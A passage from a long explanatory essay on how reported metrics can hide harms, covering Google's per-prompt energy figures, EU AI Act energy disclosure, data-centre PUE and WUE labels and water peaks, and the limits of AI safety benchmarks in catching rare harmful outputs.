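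Accurate information may still change nothing. After the United States required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. This left people with a sesame allergy with fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without showing which ones mattered.

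The argument draws mostly on other industries, and Shen and colleagues wrote before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models, so it is too early to say how well the European form will work. But even a complete and accurate form helps only if somebody can act on it. If every model that writes well has trained on copyrighted books, a customer who objects has no other model to switch to.

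## What a figure includes: energy per prompt

A company that agrees to report its energy use still has to decide what to count. Companies faced this problem in carbon accounting long before they had chatbots. Many follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules that sorts emissions into three "scopes".

### Scopes, and two ways to count electricity

Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, for example from the diesel generators at a data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, including the factories that made its computer chips. If an AI developer rents computers from a cloud company, the emissions from powering them normally count under the cloud company's scope 2 and the developer's scope 3. The developer could therefore train enormous models and still report very little under scopes 1 and 2.

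The protocol also has two methods for scope 2. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method gives a company credit for clean electricity that it has contracted to buy. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 400 kilograms. If its owner buys wind power certificates for 700 kilowatt-hours and counts the rest at the grid average, its market-based emissions are 120 kilograms, even though the data centre draws the same electricity from the same grid.

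### Google's median prompt

In August 2025 Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The prompt also emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, or five drops. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

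The same paper gives a second energy figure of 0.10 Wh, using a narrower measurement boundary closer to that of earlier studies.

| What uses the energy | Narrow boundary (Wh) | Wide boundary (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while they work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory beside them | Left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines on standby | Left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | Left out | 0.02 |
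| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The figures for the AI chips differ because the narrow method uses data from only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a benchmark run on busy machines. That choice accounts for 0.04 Wh of the gap, and the other 0.10 Wh is energy use that the narrow method doesn't count.

Even the wide boundary excludes users' phones and computers, the networks outside Google, data storage and the training of the model. Training is awkward to include because the energy it adds to each prompt depends on how many prompts the model eventually answers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for example, took 3,500 megawatt-hours to train. That adds 0.35 Wh per prompt if the model answers 10 billion prompts, which is more than Google's whole figure, but a negligible 0.0035 Wh if it answers a trillion.

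The carbon figure is market-based. Google's electricity emissions in 2024 were 94 grams per kilowatt-hour by that method and 345 by the location-based method. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, that is 0.023 or 0.083 grams. Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 grams for scopes 1 and 3, mostly from making the hardware, so their published figure of 0.03 grams would be about 0.09 by the location-based method.

Google's water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. Elsworth and colleagues multiply the computing energy by Google's average water use per kilowatt-hour, which leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The French company Mistral AI reported 45 millilitres for a typical response from its chatbot, about 170 times Google's figure. Mistral's number came from a life-cycle assessment, which normally counts water used to make electricity and hardware, so the two companies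 probably measured different things.

### What the median hides

To find the median, Google works out the average energy per prompt for each model behind the chatbot and ranks them from lowest to highest. It then goes up the list until it has covered half of all prompts, and reports the average for the model it has reached.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 prompts go to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh on average, 30 go to a larger one that uses 1 Wh, and 10 go to a reasoning model that uses 10 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 1.42 Wh. If the reasoning model's energy use per prompt doubled, the mean would rise to 2.42 Wh and the median would stay at 0.2 Wh.

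Elsworth and colleagues defend the median by noting that a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, and that these outliers vary a lot over time. The median is therefore a better guide than the mean for ordinary users who want to know how much energy their own prompts use. But a grid operator needs the total, which is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, and the paper doesn't report either of those figures.

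### Google's case and the critics'

Google has a good defence of its boundary, which is that it counts what it controls and can therefore improve, including idle machines, which other studies usually ignore. A figure that covered only chips would give a company no reason to run the rest of the data centre more efficiently. Google also included emissions from making its hardware, which few studies do, and published a figure 2.4 times as high as the narrow method would have given. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an average of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query without saying what it covered.

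Before Google's paper appeared, *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argued that renewable energy certificates let companies significantly under-report their emissions from AI, and that location-based accounting should be mandatory. The choice of accounting method can determine whether reported emissions rise or fall. *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* (Gomes, 2025) said that Google cut its data-centre energy emissions by 12% in 2024 even though its electricity use grew by 27%. The 12% cut matches the market-based figures. Location-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so by that method total emissions would have risen by about 20%.

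Switching to location-based accounting matters much less for Google's other big claim, that the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold and its emissions 44-fold in the year to May 2025. Electricity-related emissions would still have fallen about 35-fold, rather than 47-fold.

Clean-energy contracts can help pay for new wind and solar farms, so it's reasonable for a company to report them. But it's a problem when people see only the market-based number. Google did publish both emission factors, so anyone can recalculate the carbon figure. The median is the more serious limitation because nobody outside the company can convert it into a mean.

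### One answer or one delegated task

Published estimates of the energy used for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of 100. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 estimates of AI's energy use from 13 sources, records what each estimate counted. Of the 132 with an energy value, 127 counted the AI chips, 94 fully counted cooling and other overhead, and only one fully counted idle machines.

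Bahi then adjusted the estimates to a common boundary that includes the whole server and the data centre's overhead but leaves out idle machines and manufacturing. If a study measured only the chips, for instance, he multiplied its result by 1.72, the ratio of Google's 0.24 Wh to its 0.14 Wh. The adjustment is imperfect. It turns Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh into 0.17 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh, partly because it cannot correct for the fact that the narrow figure covers only the most efficient data centres.

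Estimates differ much less when they describe similar work on similar systems. Five estimates for the default versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a comparable large service, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. The choice of functional unit therefore affects the figure far more than the choice of boundary.

| Functional unit | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Compared with a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
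| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 times |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 times |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 times |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 times |

A coding agent uses so much energy because one instruction sets off many calls to the model, and each call processes the earlier files and messages again. Developers store some of that earlier work in a cache, so reprocessing it takes less energy. The analyst Simon Couch estimated 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache. At those rates, a task with 20,000 output tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 2 million tokens read from the cache would use 39 + 39 + 78 = 156 Wh.

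Half of that comes from the cache, and no provider discloses how much energy reading from the cache takes. Another analyst, Zeke Hausfather, assumed it takes between 1% and 25% of the energy of new input, which puts the same task at 86 to 273 Wh. Bahi's 150 Wh comes from a single source based on one person's usage, and he counts it among the least certain values in the database. But even the bottom of its range, 60 Wh, is about 180 times the figure for a short answer.

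Bahi also gives a rule for converting such figures into average demand on the grid. If each person uses E watt-hours a day, a billion people use E gigawatt-hours a day, which is an average draw of E/24 gigawatts.

- Ten short answers a day: 10 × 0.34 = 3.4 Wh, and 3.4/24 ≈ 0.14 gigawatts
- One agent task a day: 150 Wh, and 150/24 = 6.25 gigawatts

Over a year, the ten answers would take about 1.2 terawatt-hours and the agent task about 55. The agent task's total is roughly a tenth of what the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026. Given the range in the table, the agent task could need from 2.5 to 12 gigawatts; a large nuclear reactor produces about one. Neither calculation includes training or idle machines, and both assume that efficiency stays the same.

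Google could keep cutting the energy of its median prompt while its users' total energy consumption rose because more of them had handed their work to agents. Reporting energy per prompt suited chatbots reasonably well, but for agents, companies would need to report energy per task or per user. Bahi found that no provider had published measurements for a commercial agent system.

### How 3 watt-hours became common knowledge

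Most developers publish no energy figure. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Before 2019, none of the developers directly disclosed a model's energy use or emissions. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell as more developers kept their models proprietary and put less about the environment in their release reports. Some developers published enough for others to estimate these figures, such as the training compute or the model itself, but by early 2025 most notable models lacked even that.

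Disclosure is even less common when models are weighted by use. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, went through models with no disclosure, and only 2% went through a model with direct disclosure.

Journalists and researchers filled the gap with a guess. Luccioni and colleagues trace the widely repeated claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Google had put an average search at 0.3 Wh in 2009, and ten times that is 3 Wh. But Hennessy did not work for OpenAI, and web search had changed a great deal since 2009. Elsworth and colleagues instead describe the 3 Wh estimate as a calculation from hardware specifications and assumptions about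 prompt length. The estimate is about nine times Bahi's value for a short answer today.

The 3 Wh figure spread anyway. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption. Of these, 53 gave the figure or said that a request used ten times as much energy as a search, and only five called for caution or more transparency.

AI's energy use got plenty of attention while companies said very little about it, so a harm without a reported metric doesn't always go unnoticed. But people focused on an estimate that made the energy use of a chatbot answer look much higher than it probably was. Luccioni and colleagues think such overestimates hurt developers' reputations and make developers even less willing to disclose their energy use. A company with favorable figures can respond by publishing them, as Google did two months later.

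### Do people use an energy label?

People might choose differently if they saw better energy figures when picking a model. Klesel and Messer (2026) tested this in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* with 365 people in the United Kingdom. Each person chose between two fictional language models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy grade for each model, modelled on the European Union's appliance labels. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model had a B.

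Adding energy grades raised the share of participants who chose the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%, a very large effect for a small change to a screen. The effect was stronger among people who cared more about the environment. The result fits the experience with restaurant grades in Los Angeles, which people also see just as they are choosing.

Both options ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, but people who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied. Their median satisfaction score was 5.33, against 6.00 for those who chose the other, and they also rated their option's quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, since the participants had been expecting a weaker model. That is plausible, but people chose their own option, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

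The researchers also examined whether choosing the greener model made people feel free to use it more. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts, but the study had very little statistical power to detect one. The label's effect would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the session took only about ten minutes and little depended on the answers. Someone with a deadline might choose a five-star model despite its B grade.

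A label of this kind also rates the model without accounting for how people use it. By Bahi's figures, a person who switched to a model that used half the energy, but gave it one coding task a day instead of ten short questions, would use about 22 times as much energy as before.

### What the EU requires

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation, but the Act does not give customers or the public a right to see it, so unpublished figures cannot inform labels or consumer choices.

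People disagree about whether the duty covers inference. The Act requires the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but lists it among details about how the provider developed the model. *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a legal and technical critique of the Act, reads this as excluding inference and proposes another interpretation that would include it. It also calls for public access to the figures. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) instead describes the law as covering both training and operations.

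Klesel and Messer cite an estimate that inference accounts for 60% of AI's energy consumption. The European Environment Agency, according to the energy publication Enlit, puts inference at 80% to 90% of AI computing. If the narrow reading is right, a provider could leave out inference and comply fully while reporting less than half of the energy its model uses.

Providers may not have to report even that much, because the EU's code of practice has an exemption for missing energy data. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption violated the AI Act and made its transparency duties unenforceable.

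The Commission held that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's summary in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026. She closed it in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot force the Commission to make them.

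The EU also still lacks an agreed way to measure what the Act requires. The Act provides for technical standards on energy efficiency, but Bundesnetzagentur notes that the standards bodies have not yet delivered them, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. Lawmakers created the duty before anyone had settled on a metric, which counts against the view that measurement has to come first. But the duty is weak without a metric, because two providers could report very different numbers for similar models, as Google did for a single prompt, and both could be following the law.

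In April 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation, which ran until 15 May, for a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that the study covers training and inference, and that its results will inform a measurement framework and the design of a possible energy and emissions label. The label would be for AI models, and is separate from a rating scheme for data centres that the Commission has already approved. The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the consultation responses.

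MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission also lacks a legal basis under the AI Act for an energy label on models. Unless the EU passes another law, the label will probably have to be voluntary, and a company whose model would be rated F has little reason to adopt it.

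## What ratios and annual totals hide: data-centre energy and water

The EU has made more progress with labels for data centres than with labels for AI models. It helps that data-centre operators already use two standard ratios, one for energy and one for water. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, compares all the energy a data centre uses with the energy its computing equipment uses:

PUE = total energy / computing energy

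If every kilowatt-hour went to the computers, PUE would be 1.0. In practice, cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply push it higher. Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, divides the water used on site by the same computing energy:

WUE = litres of water / kilowatt-hours of computing energy

Operators usually calculate both ratios over a year, and lower is better. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiled American figures for 2024 from the reports of 12 large operators. Five big technology companies had an average PUE of 1.11, while seven companies that rent out data-centre space averaged 1.35. WUE varied far more, from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour.

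### How PUE can worsen when energy use falls

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts (MW) for computing and 15 MW for everything else, so its PUE is 1.15. The owner then installs better servers that do the same work on 50 MW. They need less cooling, but some of the overhead is fixed, so total overhead falls only to 10 MW.

| | Computing (MW) | Overhead (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
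| Original site | 100 | 15 | 115 | 1.15 |
| Better servers, same work | 50 | 10 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Original site plus idle servers | 120 | 16 | 136 | 1.13 |

The better servers cut the site's electricity use by 48%, but its PUE gets worse. In the last row, the owner keeps the old servers and adds 20 MW of machines that do nothing useful, and the PUE improves.

PUE is still a reasonable measure of the building, because a company that rents out space can install better cooling but doesn't choose its customers' servers. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) puts the average PUE in Europe at about 1.6 and estimates that improving it to 1.2 would cut a data centre's electricity use by 25%. But at 1.11, the average for the five technology companies, eliminating all the overhead would save only about 10%. Any larger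 saving has to come from better servers or less computing, neither of which lowers PUE.

The ratios also don't measure growth. If an operator builds a second, identical data centre, total energy and water use doubles, but PUE and WUE stay the same. EU data centres used around 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use 114 by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). At a PUE of 1.6, computing would account for about 71 of those 114 terawatt-hours, so data centres would use more electricity than in 2024 even if operators eliminated all overhead.

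### Trading water for electricity

An operator can also improve its PUE by using more water. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) explains how the main cooling systems work. In a cooling tower, warm water from the data centre falls through a stream of outside air. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest goes back inside to collect more. A dry cooler blows outside air over a sealed heat exchanger, so no water evaporates. This works well as long as the air is cooler than the liquid inside. On very hot days the operator may also have to run a chiller, a large refrigeration machine whose compressor uses electricity.

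Technology companies report that water-cooled data centres can use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The difference over a whole year can be smaller. Han and colleagues cite two Nevada sites that belong to the same company. The one that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the one that relies heavily on evaporation.

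For example, suppose two sites each use 100 MW for computing all year. One uses dry coolers, with a PUE of 1.20 and almost no water. The other uses evaporation, with a PUE of 1.10 and a WUE of 0.9. The second site saves 10 MW, or 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. It uses about 788 million litres of water, or 9 litres for each kilowatt-hour saved, though using less electricity also saves some water at power stations. That trade may be good in a rainy region with an overloaded grid and bad in a dry region with plenty of solar power, but PUE alone would make the second site look better in both.

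### The EU's data-centre label

Since 2024, EU law has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what they must report, including their energy and water use. But Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites an unnamed Commission official as saying that only half of the roughly 770 data centres covered had reported that year.

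The label will turn these reports into grades from A to G. The March draft sets the limits in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026):

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or below | 0.1 or below |
| B | up to 1.25 | up to 0.2 |
| C | up to 1.35 | up to 0.4 |
| D | up to 1.5 | up to 0.6 |
| E | up to 1.7 | up to 0.8 |
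| F | up to 1.9 | up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

The site with 100 MW of computing and 15 MW of overhead would get an A for energy, and would drop to a B after installing the better servers. The label does show the trade-off between water and electricity, because it grades both. The evaporative site in the other example would get an A for energy and an F for water, while the dry site would get a B for energy and an A for water. An explanatory document shared by all labels would also have to describe this trade-off.

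The Commission had planned to present the label in early June but postponed it during a dispute over nuclear power (Giordano and Pollet, 2026, *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism*). It published a revised draft on 2 July. The revised draft kept the class limits, added a separate indicator for nuclear energy and changed some of the measurements behind the ratios, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* by the law firm Linklaters (2026).

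One change was to measure computing energy at the server racks instead of earlier in the power supply. Linklaters expects this to improve PUE values, but the formula implies it would worsen them. If 2 of the 100 MW in the earlier example were lost as heat before the racks, measured computing energy would fall to 98 MW and PUE would rise to 1.17, moving the site from A to B without any physical change.

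The definition of water use matters in the same way. Han and colleagues calculate WUE from the water a site consumes, mostly by evaporation. The EU counts all the fresh water that enters the site, including water that is later discharged. One of the five technology companies has a WUE of 0.10 by Han and colleagues' method, just inside class A, and about 0.13 by the EU's, which is class B. The comparison is only illustrative, because the EU will grade single sites and these figures are averages for a whole company.

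The Commission put forward the regulation on 21 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force. The first labels are due in 2027, and the July draft sets the deadline at 15 August.

### What stays confidential, and what nobody grades

The 2024 regulation treats everything an individual data centre sends to the database as a commercial secret. National governments can see their own territory's figures and the Commission can see all of them, but the public gets only national and EU totals. Under the March draft, the label will make a little more information public. It names the data centre and its operator and shows the location, size category, two grades and share of renewable energy, but not how many kilowatt-hours or litres the site used. Residents could learn that a nearby data centre had a B for water, but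 not whether it used as much water as a school or a town.

Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, raises a different objection in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026). It thinks most operators could accept the label but regrets that the label "does not address IT infrastructure efficiency". As the example of the better servers shows, this omission is serious because the largest saving a data centre can make may be in equipment that the label doesn't grade.

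The omission arose because the Commission built the label from indicators that operators already reported, which spared them extra paperwork. It also set the class limits partly from the first year's data. A grade for computing efficiency would also need an agreed unit of useful work that covers tasks as different as training a model and storing photographs. The Commission has to review the scheme by the end of 2028. Under the July draft, the review may consider adding indicators for computing equipment and some auditing of the figures.

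By then the same ratios may be legally binding. The European Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Mereu reports that the proposed limits include a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres and a WUE of no more than 0.4, both by 2030.

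This case is better evidence that metrics influence regulation than most of the earlier ones. Operators reported PUE and WUE, the Commission turned them into grades, and it is now considering limits on them but has shown no sign of limiting wasteful computing. EU legislators had already decided in 2023 that data centres should have a rating scheme, but the choice of ratios has narrowed what the next law is likely to require.

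A data centre's reported use of renewable energy can depend heavily on one line of a definition. As in carbon accounting, operators can count electricity covered by certificates, which the EU calls guarantees of origin. The March draft counted this electricity only if it came from the same part of the grid and within the same 15 minutes as the data centre's consumption, at least where such detailed certificates existed. The July draft moved the 15-minute requirement from the basic indicator to a separate one. Mereu warns that a site running on gas at night could therefore buy enough annual certificates to appear to run on renewable energy.

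Industry groups say that uniform grades ignore climate and water stress, and CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) makes the same point in its title. They are right that a litre matters more in a drought than in a wet winter. WUE adds up litres without weighting them by the harm they do, much as the Toxics Release Inventory adds up pounds. The label shows how hot the location is, but the grade doesn't adjust for it.

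### The hottest day of the year

An annual ratio also doesn't show when a data centre uses its water. A water utility needs enough pumps, pipes and treatment plants to meet demand on the busiest day of the year. Planners therefore use a "peaking factor", a customer's highest daily use divided by its average. This is typically between 1.5 and 2.5 for a utility's ordinary customers taken together, but Han and colleagues find that for data centres it often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10.

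Many new data centres save water by using dry coolers for most of the year and adding evaporation only in hot weather, perhaps 5% to 15% of the time. This greatly reduces their annual water use and improves their WUE, but it makes the peaks sharper because the water they do use is concentrated in hot days, when other users also need more.

One large data centre in Iowa used 4.30 times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month between 2022 and 2025. Its peak daily rate must be higher still, because use varies within a month. Planning guidance suggests multiplying the monthly ratio by at least 1.5 to account for this, which gives an estimated peaking factor of 4.30 × 1.5 = 6.45. Nobody outside has published the daily readings that would confirm this estimate, but the monthly readings already show a much sharper peak than those of the utility's other large customers.

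The gap is wider in the plans for an AI data centre in Wisconsin. The company requested up to 700,000 gallons of water a day, about 30 times the 23,000 or so it expects to use on average. Its expected use for a whole year, about 8.4 million gallons, equals 12 days at the full amount. Companies often request more than they expect to need, so the real peak may be lower, but the utility still has to keep the requested capacity available.

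A better water grade can therefore go with a bigger burden on the local water system. Here are two hypothetical sites that each run 100 MW of computing, and so use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day:

| | Uses water only on hot days | Uses some water all year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual WUE | 0.1 (class A) | 0.3 (class C) |
| Average day | 63,000 gallons | 190,000 gallons |
| Peaking factor | 10 | 2.2 |
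| Peak day | 630,000 gallons | 420,000 gallons |

The site with the A grade uses a third as much water over the year but needs 50% more capacity from the utility. Han and colleagues propose a second ratio, peak WUE, which is the highest WUE on any single day. If the computing load is steady, peak WUE equals the annual WUE multiplied by the peaking factor, so the A-grade site would score 1.0 and the other site 0.66. For a data centre in Leesburg, Virginia, they put the planned peak at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, while the same operator's sites across Northern Virginia had an annual average of 0.14.

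### How much new water capacity?

Han and colleagues also project how much water capacity data centres will need nationally. Their baseline assumes that data centres keep using as much water per kilowatt-hour as they did in 2024. If computing grows quickly, they would use an average of 402 million gallons a day by 2030. Multiplying by a peaking factor of 4.5 gives a required capacity of 1,809 million gallons a day, up from 357 million in 2024. That increase is the top of the baseline range for new capacity, which is 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day. The researchers value this new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion. If water use per kilowatt-hour fell by 10% a year, the new capacity needed would be 227 to 604 million gallons a day.

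The peak-to-average factor of 4.5 is a judgment based on scattered public records, because operators rarely disclose their peaks. It is lower than the factor in many individual cases, but the projection depends directly on it. A factor of 3 would put the baseline at about 465 to 967 million gallons a day. The comparison with New York City also needs care, because the city's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day is an average, while the projection is of peak capacity. Fast-growing data centres would add an average of about 320 million gallons a day, roughly a third of what New York uses.

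Data centres would take 0.6% to 1.1% of the water withdrawn by American public systems in 2030, but this annual total hides local shortages, since spare water in New York can't supply a small town in Georgia. When a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". A developer refused water may switch to dry cooling. Its water figures then look excellent because its use falls close to zero, but it puts more demand on the electricity grid during heatwaves.

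### Governing without a published figure

A utility reads its customers' meters, so it knows their peak use and can act on it without a public metric. In 2022 West Des Moines Water Works said it would consider new data centres only if they could significantly reduce their peak use. In Britain, Thames Water has reportedly discussed restricting data centres' water use in the hottest periods. Both utilities had a reason to act, since they would have to maintain the supply. Residents and officials in other towns can't easily learn what to ask for, because the capacity promised to a data centre is often confidential.

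Lawmakers haven't waited for good data either. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data-centre water introduced in the United States since January 2025, although many large operators still don't disclose water use for individual sites. Researchers have to estimate it, and he shows that differences in study design alone can change the national figure about 24-fold. The political account of disclosure predicts this sort of policymaking around a visible local problem. But without figures for each site, legislators can't easily tell whether a rule should limit a data centre's annual water use, its highest daily use or both.

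PUE and WUE also don't measure the effect on household bills, since a data centre could have the same values whether its owner or its neighbours paid for the pipes. Newton County expected upgrades for new industry and future growth to raise water rates by 33% over two years unless it found outside money, compared with the usual rise of about 2% a year. Some developers pay for upgrades. Amazon has committed up to $400 million to public water infrastructure for its new data centres in Louisiana, and state laws often require large users to contribute their share.

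The EU's reporting indicators also omit noise and air pollution. They cover energy, power, temperature settings, waste heat, water and renewable energy. Data centres have increasingly built their own power plants, usually gas-fired, where the grid can't supply them. Under the March draft, operators would report energy from on-site generators separately, in kilowatt-hours, but that figure would not measure the generators' emissions or appear on the label.

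In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began using gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to get power sooner than the grid could provide it. The following spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, none of which then had an air permit. Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. How much they worsened the air residents breathed was disputed. But the data centre's PUE could have been the same if it had drawn that power from the grid.

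American law regulates such emissions through air permits. The argument in Memphis was largely about whether temporary turbines needed a permit, and in July 2025 the county health department issued one for 15 of them. The turbines could be regulated even though PUE doesn't account for their emissions, but people had to find them by looking at photographs.

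## What tests can detect: benchmark scores

Nothing measures a model's safety directly, the way a meter measures a data centre's water use, so developers and governments rely on tests. The best-known of these are benchmarks. Turning a worry about AI into a benchmark score takes several steps, and a harm can be left out at any of them.

### From a concern to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the correct ones. Developers average the results and claim that a model with a high average reasons well.

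Safety benchmarks work the same way. A researcher who worries that chatbots will help fraudsters might write 300 requests for help with fraud, use a second model to label each answer as a refusal or as help, and report the percentage of refusals.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. The fraud benchmark would have low construct validity if its 300 requests were blunt and real fraudsters disguised theirs. Similarly, a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model could do well on it and still fail on problems with awkward ones.

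Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety is especially hard to test because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean.

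### A good average with a fatal error behind it

Suppose a national health service is choosing between two chatbots that answer questions about medicines. It tests both on the same 1,000 questions. Chatbot A gets 990 right and chatbot B gets 980 right, and all their mistakes on the test are harmless, such as giving the wrong colour for a tablet. But chatbot A also recommends a fatal dose about once in every 100,000 answers, and chatbot B never does.

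The chance that chatbot A gives at least one fatal answer in its test is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 1%. The health service would need to ask about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one. If it chose chatbot A and patients asked a million questions a day, about ten of the answers would contain a fatal recommendation.

Catching the error would not have changed the ranking either. The average gives a fatal dose the same weight as a wrong colour, so replacing one correct answer in the test with a fatal one would have lowered chatbot A's score from 99.0% to 98.9%, still above chatbot B's 98.0%.

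Experiments with real models show that a single round of testing can miss many of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. When they took one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they took 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%. Most people would never see these answers, but some could, because a popular service handles far more than 10,000 requests.

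Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while people send billions a day to models in use, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They propose estimating how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolating from the riskiest ones to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions as the test, but it shows that a test can help forecast failures too rare to appear in it.

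Few safety benchmarks measure how severe harms are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 graded harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the grades. They also found that 81% tested only for known risks. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

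Safety engineers usually multiply the probability of a failure by its severity. Yu and colleagues do this for a model that failed 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright tests. They assume a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, 1% of which resemble those tests, so the model would fail about 216 times a year. If 0.2% of those failures led to legal action, at an average of $31,591 in damages, the expected cost would be about $14,000 a year. The estimate is rough, and the cost could be hundreds of times higher on a large platform, but it gives a company some idea of how much the failures matter, which the 0.6% failure rate alone does not.

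### What the popular benchmarks test

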